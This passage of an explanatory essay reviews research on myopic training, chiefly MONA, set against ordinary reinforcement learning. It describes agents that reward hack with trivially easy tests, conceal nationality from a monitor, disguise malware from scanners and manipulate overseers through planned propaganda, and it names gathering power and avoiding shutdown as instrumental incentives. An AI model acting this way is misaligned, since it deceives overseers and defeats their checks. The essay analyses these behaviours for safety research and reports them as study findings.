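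In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step, so an error now buys greater accuracy later. Another test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
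|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. An agent with a discount factor of zero should defect.

Simple learners passed both tests and almost never exploited the hidden incentive. They often failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Each learner was still short-sighted, but selection favoured those whose earlier actions had improved their later results. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

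To find out why, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that maximised total reward over several steps, and the agents again cooperated. The agents stopped cooperating when the outer process counted only one step. Population-based training, by contrast, led to cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also exploited a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to be in the better row of the table.

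An experiment using Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer process confirmed that this correlation could be enough. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent couldn't see its previous move, so its estimate for each action mixed the two rows. Since it usually repeated its previous move, each action's estimate came mostly from steps that followed the same action. A table of Q-values is a critic, and this one had learned to predict only the next reward, but its estimates led the agent to give up that reward for later ones.

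The same distinction between training and selection applies to a critic in an actor-critic system. Suppose an actor chooses between a risky option, which pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a safe one, which always pays 0.9. It takes the option with the higher estimate 95% of the time and tries the other one 5% of the time:

| Critic's estimates (risky, safe) | Actor's usual choice | Critic's average squared error | Average reward |
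|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9 (accurate) | Risky | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.8, 0.9 (too low for the risky option) | Safe | 0.05 | 0.905 |

Temporal-difference learning would correct the second critic, because the risky option yields an average of 1 when the actor tries it. But a developer who trained many critics and kept those with the lowest average error would choose the second. It predicts worse than the first, and has a lower error only because it keeps the actor away from unpredictable outcomes.

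Choosing critics by the reward their actors earn would avoid that mistake, but it would favour any estimates that raise the long-term return, whether or not they are accurate. In the camera example, it would favour a critic that leads the actor to the double delivery. Developers who train several versions of a system and keep the one with the best results apply some of this selection pressure, even if every step of training is short-sighted.

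Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. This brought failures in both tests close to the level of simple learners, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. The remedy didn't work well in their more realistic experiment, a simulated news service where recommendations change both what users like and which users stay. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed the users faster. The faster change appeared only in recommenders above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't learn to benefit from changing the users.

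### Could a critic search for plans?

A critic may need to plan to predict value, just as an actor may need to plan to choose actions. The Sokoban agent's actor and critic probably shared most of their network, so the same internal search could serve both.

Searching for an accurate prediction is different from searching for a prediction that will have a desired effect. To do the second, a critic would have to represent how the actor responds to its estimates, prefer some responses to others, and give up accuracy when a false estimate would lead to a response it preferred. Training would correct a false estimate whenever the actor tried the action, but not if the estimate kept the actor from trying it. An ordinary mistake could persist for the same reason, so the actor's behaviour alone might not show which kind of critic had produced it.

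Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, is moderately optimistic that a value function can remain just a value function, because designers can tailor its structure and training to that narrow job. Others add that training puts less pressure on a system's components to develop their own planners if the system already has one built in. Both arguments concern what training is likely to produce, and internal search is more useful in a critic that has to solve harder prediction problems.

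### Has the foresight only moved?

Hubinger's 2021 proposal to build a short-sighted model drew a more general objection. The model would have an objective such as imitating HCH, an idealised person who can consult copies of themselves. It would give far-sighted answers because HCH would, but it would optimise only for matching each of HCH's answers.

In the discussion that followed, one participant predicted how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent sceptic of such proposals, would reply. On this account, some tasks inherently require choosing actions for their distant consequences, so if a short-sighted model can do them, the far-sightedness must have been "wrapped up somewhere else". Here it would be in HCH, which would then be dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough. Finding a replacement for HCH that is both capable and safe would be about as hard as the original alignment problem.

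Hubinger agreed that HCH probably isn't capable enough but thought it was unlikely to be dangerous. He suggested more powerful one-step objectives, such as choosing the hypothesis that best combines HCH's prior judgement with the evidence. Another participant replied that if the model imitates a far-sighted process well enough to do useful work, it will also imitate its tendency to deceive. If it doesn't, it will probably lack the ability that made the process worth imitating. On this view, the ability and the deception come from the same kind of reasoning about consequences, so a simple restriction like short-sightedness can't separate them.

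Hubinger accepted that imitating something deceptive produces deception, and proposed imitating something that isn't deceptive. The model would be safer because it would add no deception of its own. Designers can't run HCH itself, because it would require far too much computation. Short-sighted training is meant to produce a copy of a trusted process that needs far less computation, without introducing new dangers. Yudkowsky replied that the copies would be imperfect, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would be lethal. Hubinger thought this a fair objection to plain imitation, but not to a model that actually had the intended objective.

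Hubinger's defence requires a trustworthy source. HCH is supposed to be trustworthy because its answers come from a person whose values the designers accept. Nothing in temporal-difference learning makes a critic trustworthy in this way. An outcome-trained critic learns its estimates from the reward signal, so it brings in any flaws in that signal along with the foresight.

### LeCun's architecture and Byrnes's critique

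In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a general design for intelligent machines that includes a separate critic. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores them. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of the cost module. The intrinsic cost, which the designers fix, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a violation of built-in rules. The trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent's ultimate goal is to minimise intrinsic cost over the long run.

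Here the system as a whole has an explicit long-term objective. The critic estimates future intrinsic cost, and the planner searches for actions that make the total cost low.

LeCun argued that such machines could be controllable and even empathetic. Byrnes replied that this depends on an unsolved problem, which centres on the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. A capable machine with any of these would have reason to gain control over its situation, for instance so that nobody could stop it from recharging. LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding human joy pleasant, but doesn't specify how to build them.

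In one possible method that Byrnes sketches, people would rate video frames for things like whether nearby humans are joyful, in pain or praising the machine, and a network trained on their ratings would become part of the intrinsic cost. A machine that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin might score very well, because they would seem happy and might thank it.

On this analysis, the machine will follow human intentions only if two networks generalise well. The ratings network has to judge situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict intrinsic cost for plans unlike anything the machine has experienced. Both are hard because the planner searches for plans with low predicted cost, so it tends to find cases where one of the networks is wrong. A perfect intrinsic cost would therefore not be enough if the critic generalised badly.

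A commenter pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost would probably take the world model's internal representation as input instead of raw video. Byrnes answered that this might help the ratings network generalise but would make the examples harder for people to label. The representation would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed.

Byrnes thinks the critic could become the main place to solve the problem if researchers could interpret a trained critic well enough to check directly whether it favours the plans they want. They would then not need a perfect intrinsic cost. Byrnes also thinks it helps that the value function is a separate component with a known role and training process, even if nobody can explain the numbers inside it. Another researcher doubted that the components' labels would mean much after training, because the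 actor and critic may each develop their own specialised world model, and information about values may leak into components that weren't designed to hold it.

One reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture (also called H-JEPA) that might address Byrnes's objections. It argues that plans that exploit the critic's errors are an unsolved problem even in humans, who also mistake dangerous ideas for clever ones. It recommends relying more on scientific models than on intuitive guesses, and continually bringing people and AI systems into agreement on those models, but doesn't present these measures as solutions.

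LeCun's public comments are more about alignment in general than about the critic. He expects the problem to be manageable, says detailed claims are speculative until someone has a design for human-level AI, and compares safety work to the gradual refinement that made turbojets reliable. Byrnes argues that researchers should work out how to give the cost module acceptable goals before they perfect the world model and planner. Otherwise, they may know how to build a powerful agent before they know how to give it such goals.

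## How much of the safety gain survives when the foresight is an overseer's judgement?

MONA takes its foresight from an overseer's advance judgement so that flaws in the reward don't become part of the foresight. Farquhar and colleagues ran three experiments in which ordinary RL taught agents multi-step reward hacks and MONA, using the same scores, did not. The safety gain survived intact in these tests, but the tasks were short or simple. It remains unclear whether an overseer can judge actions well enough to train an agent for long and difficult work, a question Shah and Ngo argued about in 2020.

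### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent picks the action its overseer approves of, instead of working out which action has the best consequences. Shah believes he got the idea from Christiano, partly through another researcher, Jonathan Uesato. Farquhar and colleagues turned it into a training method that they could run and compare with ordinary RL.

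Training with MONA begins like ordinary RL. The agent attempts a task, and the system records each action and its immediate reward $r^I$. The overseer gives each action its foresight approval, $r^A$. The algorithm then cuts the recording into pieces one step long and adds the two scores within each piece:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Finally, a standard RL algorithm updates the agent as though each piece were a complete episode, so nothing that happens in step 5 can change the credit for step 4.

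The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule, a model fitted to human preferences, or a language model that follows written principles. It can spend days on a single score, because training does not have to happen in real time. It can also ask the agent to explain its action, although this gives the agent a chance to make a bad action sound good. For agents that operate a computer, Shah would show the overseer the immediate result of each action, mainly to prevent silly mistakes. This would slightly relax the rule against seeing results.

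A cautious overseer asks how much an action would help if they then took over and finished the task themselves. The overseer's critic in the camera example worked this way. However, such an overseer approves only of plans they could carry out alone. Farquhar and colleagues expect that asking how useful the action is if the agent carries on will often be better, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have produced. This allows more strategies but is riskier, because the overseer may foresee a hack and see nothing wrong with it.

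MONA resembles process supervision, which also scores each step of a task. But process supervision usually doesn't change the rest of the RL algorithm, so rewards for late steps still count towards earlier ones. The agent therefore learns steps that both look good and lead to high rewards later, which can include steps towards a hack that the overseer doesn't notice. MONA is closer to how chatbots are trained, one reply at a time.

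### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with ordinary RL and with MONA on identical scores to isolate the effect of one-step training. The only difference was whether the algorithm passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In Test-driven Development, the agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved short Python problems in two steps. First it wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote code, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed. The set-up imitates a future in which developers depend on an AI system to help define what counts as good work.

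An agent can cheat here by writing correct tests that are trivially easy to pass, such as tests that all have the same answer. The table shows why only ordinary RL encourages this. I­ts pass rates are invented, but the weight on the score for the tests is the real one, a tenth of the weight on the code:

| Tests the agent writes | Weighted score for the tests | Share of its own tests passed | Credit for the tests, ordinary RL | Credit for the tests, MONA |
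|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivially easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary RL favours the easy tests by 0.4. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer either set.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary RL and ten with MONA. The ordinary RL agents earned more reward during training than the MONA agents, but their code did worse on good tests that neither group saw. A developer who compared the two methods by measured reward alone would have picked the agents that cheated. The MONA agents also came across the cheating strategy during training, so they could have learned it.

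The researchers had to adjust their setup to get this result. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to be a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions so that training had something to improve. In early versions of the task, the model hardly ever tried to cheat, and both methods produced safe agents. The experiment therefore shows how each method handles a hack once the agent has found it, but not how often agents would find one in normal use.

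The Loan Application experiment used the same model on invented loan applications. The agent first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewrite. The decisions rewarded as correct matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent could average $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ by relying on cash flow, or 1 if it knew the nationality and discriminated on that basis.

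Over five runs with each method, MONA scored about as well as an agent can without knowing the nationality, and ordinary RL scored close to the maximum. Both almost completely avoided the monitor's penalty. To find out what the decisions depended on, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' stayed about the same. Ordinary RL had taught its agents to keep information about nationality in the rewrite in a form the monitor missed.

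The monitor's penalty may not have caused this concealment. The team later found that they had mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality in one experiment, and the results were almost the same. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly. If so, the model hid the information rather than dropping it because of the reward for the later decision, and under MONA the rewrite gets no credit for that reward.

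The approval in these two tasks supplied very little foresight. It didn't reward tests for covering the problem or rewritten applications for including the facts a lender needs. The model must have had much of that skill before training, and MONA gave it no incentive to stop using it. These experiments are good evidence that MONA can stop a flawed reward from corrupting an earlier step, but weak evidence that an overseer can teach an agent to plan.

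### Longer horizons and noisier approval

In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, the approval did contain foresight. This is the full version of the camera example, on a 4 by 4 grid. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The camera ends the episode if it sees a box go in.

Farquhar and colleagues wrote down the intended reward, which gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. They computed the best policy for that reward and used its values as the approval, so no person scored the actions. They varied both the agent's horizon and the amount of random noise in the approval.

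An agent with a horizon of $M$ steps maximises its rewards over those steps plus the overseer's approval of where they lead. This is the short-plan-plus-critic design with an overseer's judgement in place of the learned critic. It is MONA when the horizon is one step and ordinary RL when the horizon is as long as the episode. At horizons in between, the agent's later choices affect the return that its earlier choices aim for. Farquhar and colleagues find the consequences hard to predict but expect them to be milder than those of full long-term optimisation.

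With exact approval, only agents with longer horizons hacked, but with noisy approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. This is partly because noise can make a wrong move look best. There is no discounting, so a move that brings a box closer to the hole typically raises the total reward the agent can still earn by only 0.01, the penalty for one move. In one test the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, which is 90 times as large. An agent that plans several steps ahead can use the real rewards to find the hole, so it depends less on the approval.

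Even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues could still find a horizon long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to discover the hack. The range of such horizons depends on how complicated the hack is. In another version of the task, where blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes, agents that needed more boxes could look further ahead without hacking. The overall pattern was the same on a larger grid, which lengthened both the hack and the intended task.

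These researchers could choose a safe horizon because they could count the hacks. Designers who use MONA because they can't detect hacks couldn't choose one this way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and advise guessing cautiously how complex a hack might be.

Very noisy approval can also be worse than none. Agents with no approval hacked less, although they needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

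Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works only by keeping agents from discovering the hack. They started training from a neural network that always hacked, and MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it needed to learn that behaviour from scratch. Ordinary RL with the same kind of network learned the hack in two of three trials. In the third, the agent did not hack and earned much less reward.

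### Do an overseer's mistakes do less damage?

Shah thinks mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward because the two tend to encourage different behaviour. Most simple rewards give a capable agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. Approval encourages these actions only if the overseer approves of them. Shah's example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles instead of finishing the race, because the automatic reward encouraged it. A person scoring each action would not have approved of the circling.

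After the MONA paper came out, another researcher asked whether agents trained this way would just learn actions that impress the overseer and achieve nothing. In reply, Shah gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer mistakenly approves of the agent clicking on "Menu". At the next step, the overseer can see what has happened so far and should approve of going back and then clicking on "Book", so the mistake adds only a couple of clicks.

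Ngo was not convinced that approval has this advantage, because a person who notices a bad strategy while giving approval could also notice it while giving rewards and correct the reward. On this view, the mistakes that matter are the ones nobody notices. Ngo agreed that one-step training forces the overseer to keep watching, but doubted that anyone would accept its drawbacks for that reason alone.

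Ngo's main objection was that an overseer who scores actions in advance has to know which ones will turn out well. AlphaGo's developers only had to reward the program for winning. If they had first needed to understand the advantages of each move, Ngo thought, its development would have taken years or decades longer. The same difficulty arises on a small scale when an agent sends an email. With ordinary RL, the overseer can wait for the reply before giving a reward, but with one-step training the overseer has to decide immediately whether the email was good. Ngo conceded that the difference shrinks for plans that take years, because nobody can wait that long to give feedback, so every method needs some prediction.

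Ngo also argued that an overseer good enough at prediction would be open to manipulation again. For example, designers might have an agent write bestselling novels one paragraph at a time because they think a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book and so encounters the propaganda. The propaganda sways the overseer slightly, so it gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score. Training then reinforces the planning that produced that paragraph.

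Ngo thought the overseer could not predict that propaganda is coming without imagining what it says, because the propaganda might be part of what makes the book sell, and the overseer has to study it to find out. Vague predictions would avoid the manipulation but would make the overseer a poor teacher. To train an agent that builds rockets, for example, the overseer must recognise the right nuts and bolts months before the agent uses them. Predictions could be both useful and safe if manipulation depended on finer details than engineering does, but Ngo expected engineering to depend on the finer details.

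Shah's answer was to make the overseer more capable than the agent. In iterated amplification, people judge hard questions with help from AI systems. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges. These combinations of people and AI systems are too slow to use as the final system, but they could train a fast agent that is better than any person and still weaker than its overseer. The agent could find new strategies, as long as the overseer could have found them too.

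Shah also doubted that overseers must judge actions by their consequences, since people act mostly on habits and rules of thumb. Most people, for example, reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and they don't calculate the results first. Ngo replied that such judgements don't help much with an agent that is supposed to discover new strategies, because nobody knows in advance how good its individual actions are. The overseer would have to estimate the outcome and turn that estimate into a score, and it would be easier to wait for the outcome.

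They agreed that this was their main disagreement. Shah accepted that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences, but expected that overseers could remain more intelligent than their agents.

Another participant doubted that mistaken approvals would add up to a dangerous plan, because a long plan to gain power would need many separate judgements to fit together. Ngo again replied that an overseer's mistakes are not independent.

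### Which arguments do the experiments test?

The experiments support part of Shah's case. The scorer in the coding task ignored coverage, and the monitor in the loan task missed concealed information. Ordinary RL taught agents to exploit both gaps over two steps, and MONA did not. So a mistake in the scores can do less damage when the algorithm doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps. The overseer didn't need to be more intelligent than the agent, since the same version of Gemini filled both roles in each task.

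They don't test Ngo's argument about manipulation, because none of the overseers predicted what the agent would do later, so an agent could not have influenced them through their forecasts. One checked test cases, another looked for references to nationality, and the third was a table of values for a policy that never hacks. The errors in the camera task were also random, so they didn't generally favour the hack, whereas an overseer who thinks double deliveries are fine would make mistakes that all favour it.

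Farquhar and colleagues describe a form of Ngo's problem themselves. If the overseer of the loan agent asks a prediction market how each rewritten application will affect the final reward, traders might notice that a rewrite still reveals the nationality and bet on a high reward, without telling anyone that the agent is cheating. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

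Their paper nevertheless lists prediction markets among the possible sources of approval. Three months after releasing it, the team gave stricter advice. They said that a person giving approval should not consult a highly accurate forecast and then rate the predicted outcome, and that approval should reflect only futures a trusted person can imagine and understand. This protects against hacks the overseer would never think of, but it also limits the foresight that approval can supply, which was Ngo's other objection.

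There is even less evidence about whether MONA can produce highly capable agents. A two-step task requires little foresight, and in Camera Dropbox the researchers had solved the problem before they scored any actions. MONA beat ordinary RL on the hidden coding tests, but only because the agent trained with ordinary RL had learned to cheat.

Heath took a first step towards a more realistic overseer by training it on examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to an intended episode and to a hacked one, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

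Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might produce the intended behaviour or the hack. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs. And the classifiers needed examples of hacking to learn from, which designers won't have for a hack they can't recognise.

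### What designers give up

Single-step hacks remain possible. In the coding task, some agents skipped the problem and wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. This stopped being the best strategy because Farquhar and colleagues penalised long programs, which is the usual remedy of noticing a hack and changing the reward.

Designers therefore have to choose the size of a step carefully. A step might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Longer steps are harder to judge and leave more room for harm. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage in a single step. This could severely restrict an agent far more capable than people, though nobody knows how severely. An agent that acquired long-term goals elsewhere in its training might also need only one step to commit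 itself to a later plan.

Designers also give up strategies that people can't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37. A MONA agent could still outperform people by working faster or on a larger scale, or by proposing a new strategy and explaining why it should work. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm and how much good the incomprehensible strategies could do, and on how likely an agent is to learn the harmful ones and the beneficial ones.

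Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was not worthwhile for the systems of early 2025, which were too weak to do much damage and whose reward hacking developers could usually detect and correct. They recommended better monitoring first, and expected MONA to become necessary once agents could evade detection, copy themselves or resist correction. Because this advice depends on what agents can do, it needs checking again as they improve.

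Farquhar and colleagues also warn against using the monitor's alarms as a training signal. Suppose an agent that is meant to make money online starts sending malware, and a scanner catches it. If ordinary RL penalises the agent for every alarm, the agent may learn to disguise the malware instead of no longer sending it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They argue that a MONA agent would not learn the disguise, because disguising the malware doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer. That seems right if the disguise takes preparation in earlier steps. But if the alarm lowers the score for the same step in which the agent disguises the malware, a one-step agent also gains by avoiding the alarm, and the protection depends on the overseer refusing to approve of the action.

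Farquhar and colleagues saw a use for MONA even before agents become much more capable. If developers can't accept even rare hidden failures of a safety property, and don't trust their monitor to catch every one, they may need to train with MONA despite the loss in performance.

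## What changes when the critic learns from outcomes?

If a critic keeps learning from the actor's own results, one-step training becomes ordinary RL again and the agent can learn the hacks again. But outcome information can also be useful. People who rate an AI system's advice after learning where it led are harder to fool than people who rate it immediately. Whether outcome information helps or harms depends mainly on whether the outcome measure is right.

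### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce an approval score, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The camera example shows how they differ. At the start, delivering one box scores 1. Blocking the camera scores 0.9 if one delivery follows and 1.8 if two do.

| Source of the approval | What it includes about consequences | Score for blocking the camera |
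|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The overseer's expectations of their own actions | 0.9 |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer's expectations of the agent | 0.9, or 1.8 if the overseer foresees the double delivery and sees nothing wrong with it |
| Overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor's expectations, which the overseer may not understand | 1.8 if the predictor foresees the double reward |
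| Overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | The reward the overseer actually earns | 0.9, or 1.8 if the overseer delivers both boxes without realising that this is a hack |
| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | The reward the agent earns there | 1.8 once the agent has learned to deliver both |
| Agent finishes the task for real | The actual reward | 1.8 once the agent has learned to deliver both |

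In the first three rows, the approval contains only predictions. A hack gets through if the person or market predicts a high reward and nobody objects. Farquhar and colleagues used the approach in the second row for their main experiments.

When the overseer finishes the task, the score includes real results. The agent still gains nothing from setting up a hack that the overseer would almost never complete. But the overseer might complete one by mistake, for example by pushing in the second box because the episode didn't end after the first. The agent then has an incentive to start a hack and nudge the overseer into finishing it.

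If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, it can also complete the hack there. A perfect simulator would give it much the same incentives as ordinary RL. Real simulators leave things out, which gives some protection. For example, the agent can't learn to block a camera in a simulator that doesn't have one. Farquhar and colleagues think this approach loses most of MONA's benefits, and that designers could just as well use ordinary RL in the simulator. Playing out the real episode and scoring actions by the final reward has no safety benefit.

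The ranking depends on how accurate the predictions are. A market that forecast the agent's final reward perfectly would give each action the same average score as playing out the real episode, so it would bring back the same hacks.

### Where a standard critic belongs

A standard outcome-trained critic, fitted to the actor's own real episodes, belongs in the last row of the table. The training equations show why.

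Suppose MONA's approval for an action is the discounted return that actually followed it, $\gamma G_{t+1}$. Adding the immediate reward gives $r_t + \gamma G_{t+1} = G_t$, which is the full return. A policy-gradient algorithm then changes the actor's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and the return sets the size of the change. This is the basic policy-gradient update of ordinary RL. Splitting the episode into one-step pieces makes no difference, because the return in each piece already includes all later rewards.

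Now replace the observed return $G_{t+1}$ with a critic's estimate $V_w(s_{t+1})$. Subtracting $V_w(s_t)$ as well doesn't favour any action, since it is the same for all of them. The update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, so this is the standard actor-critic update of ordinary RL.

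Unlike a replay of the real episode, the critic scores an action before its consequences are observed, based on what followed similar actions in the past. If the actor keeps exploring and the critic keeps learning, this difference only delays the hack. Farquhar and colleagues exclude several existing methods of automatically scoring individual steps because those scores depend on observed consequences.

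Critics trained on other data belong elsewhere in the table. If a critic learns only from episodes that a trusted overseer finished, it estimates what the overseer would earn, so it belongs with the overseer who finishes the task. A critic trained on the agent's simulated episodes belongs with the simulator. A critic that learns from an earlier version of the agent and then stops learning is harder to place. Its estimates can't reflect hacks that the agent discovers later, but they still include whatever the earlier version's behaviour earned.

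### When a frozen model finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested a frozen source of outcomes in a version of their Loan Application task, where the agent rewrites loan applications and the reward favours discrimination by nationality. A frozen model read each rewritten application and made its own decision. The reward for that decision was used as the approval for the rewrite. The agent still trained on one step at a time.

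The multi-step hack returned. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, and the frozen model responded to that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality stated in the applications, the agent's own loan decisions changed too.

Two rewrites from the ordinary RL version of the task show how subtle this can be. Both concern a 38-year-old teacher who earns $61,468 a year, spends $61,113 and wants to borrow $5,000, and neither mentions nationality. When the application described a Welsh woman, whom the biased reward favoured, the rewrite cited a very low debt-to-income ratio as a strength and described the loan as small. The rewrite for an English woman instead cited her very low disposable income as a concern.

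Freezing the second model was meant to stop the agent from cooperating with its future self. A writer and reader that learn together can develop a private code, which a frozen reader can't learn. But this reader already responded to praise and doubt, so the agent only had to learn when to use each.

To measure the incentive, suppose the frozen model follows the tone of a rewrite with probability $q$, and a correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. If the tone always matches the decision that nationality predicts, the average reward is $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$. If it matches the applicant's cash flow instead, which predicts the rewarded decision only 70% of the time, the average is $0.4(2q-1)$. With $q = 0.8$, these rewards are 0.6 and 0.24. For any $q$ above one half, slanting the text by nationality earns 2.5 times the reward of slanting it by cash flow, so the agent benefits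 even if the frozen model often ignores the tone.

The causal diagram also changes. The rewrite affects the frozen model's decision, which affects the approval, so the actor has a control incentive over that decision. MONA's Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply because it assumes no such path. The actor optimised only one step, but that step's score included the result of the next step.

A critic fitted to the frozen model's past decisions would remove this path, but it would still score slanted rewrites higher if it were accurate enough to capture the effect of tone. A less accurate critic might miss that effect and prevent the hack by accident. The experiment used actual decisions, so it doesn't show how often a learned critic would reward the hack.

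### A learned approval that had seen hacks

Heath's pilot in the Camera Dropbox grid world did use learned approval. Its best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

Heath varied the kind of approval, the actor's horizon (one step or four), the number of training examples for the approval model (512 or 2,048) and the length of training. None of the agents with learned approval resumed frequent hacking, but most failed at the task. The best one had an average return of −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets for wandering until the 50-step limit.

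The best agent trained for the equivalent of only about 30 full-length episodes, and no run lasted more than twice as long. Heath also suggests the approval may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour, safe or unsafe.

This pilot would not have tested a standard critic even with longer training, because its approval model learned from labelled examples of hacking. A critic trained on reward alone gets no such labels and would learn to assign a double delivery twice the value of a single one. Heath proposes next testing approval based on completed episodes, with either the overseer or the agent finishing the task. That would come closer to testing whether an outcome-trained critic brings the hacks back.

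### Judging an action after seeing what happened

In 2020, Ngo suggested a compromise called "semi-myopia", in which the overseer watches the whole episode before giving each action an approval score. The training algorithm still credits each action with only its own score, but the overseer no longer has to predict each action's consequences.

Learning from outcomes would answer much of Ngo's complaint that one-step training asks too much of overseers. It is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone has tried it. Later events can also reveal bad intentions. If an agent's plan changes sharply when the overseer starts to pay attention, the original plan may have been manipulative, and the overseer can then penalise the earlier step.

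Ngo also saw that this approach can reinforce manipulation. Suppose an agent's first ten actions manipulate the overseer into thinking the resulting situation is wonderful. An overseer who has watched everything will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce them. Ordinary RL would also reinforce them if the overseer gave a high reward at the end. Here the overseer credits the earlier actions for the later result, even though the algorithm does not.

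Shah had raised the same idea during their debate, in reply to the objection that overseers would lose useful information. Shah argued that the benefit of approval didn't depend entirely on hiding outcomes, since a person who had watched the whole boat race would still disapprove of the circling. But Shah agreed that if the worry is manipulation over a certain number of actions, the overseer should judge before that many have been taken. The MONA paper, which Shah helped to write, later ruled out such hindsight altogether.

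In the camera example, hindsight could help or harm, depending on what the overseer sees. An overseer who sees both deliveries and recognises them as a hack can mark down the decision to block the camera, even if they didn't foresee the problem, but one who relies on the camera sees only a successful episode with an unusually high reward. Neither Ngo nor Shah tested semi-myopia in an experiment.

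### Hindsight for a shopping assistant

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence for a related method, using chatbots that advise customers. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation. A customer who hasn't yet received the product has to predict whether it will be good, and the chatbot can influence that prediction.

Liang and colleagues express the problem as a difference between two averages. Let $z^H$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z^H)$ the benefit the customer can expect from acting in that state of mind. A rating given on the spot reflects

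$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z^H)}\big[\,U(s,z^H)\,\big]$$

where $b^H$ is what the customer believes about the world. The chatbot can raise this average by making the customer too optimistic. Their remedy, hindsight simulation, uses a separate world model with its own information $z^W$ and beliefs $P^W$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[\,U(s,z^H)\,\big]$$

The conversation still affects what the customer buys, but it no longer affects the estimate of how well the product will work. A language model simulates the purchase and its result, and the evaluator sees that result before rating the conversation.

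Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and no model in the shop has it. If the chatbot falsely claims that one does, the customer buys it and leaves happy. Liang and colleagues score an unsuitable purchase as −1 and no purchase as 0. The lie gets a higher rating than the truth if the customer rates the chatbot immediately, but a lower one if the customer waits until the television arrives.

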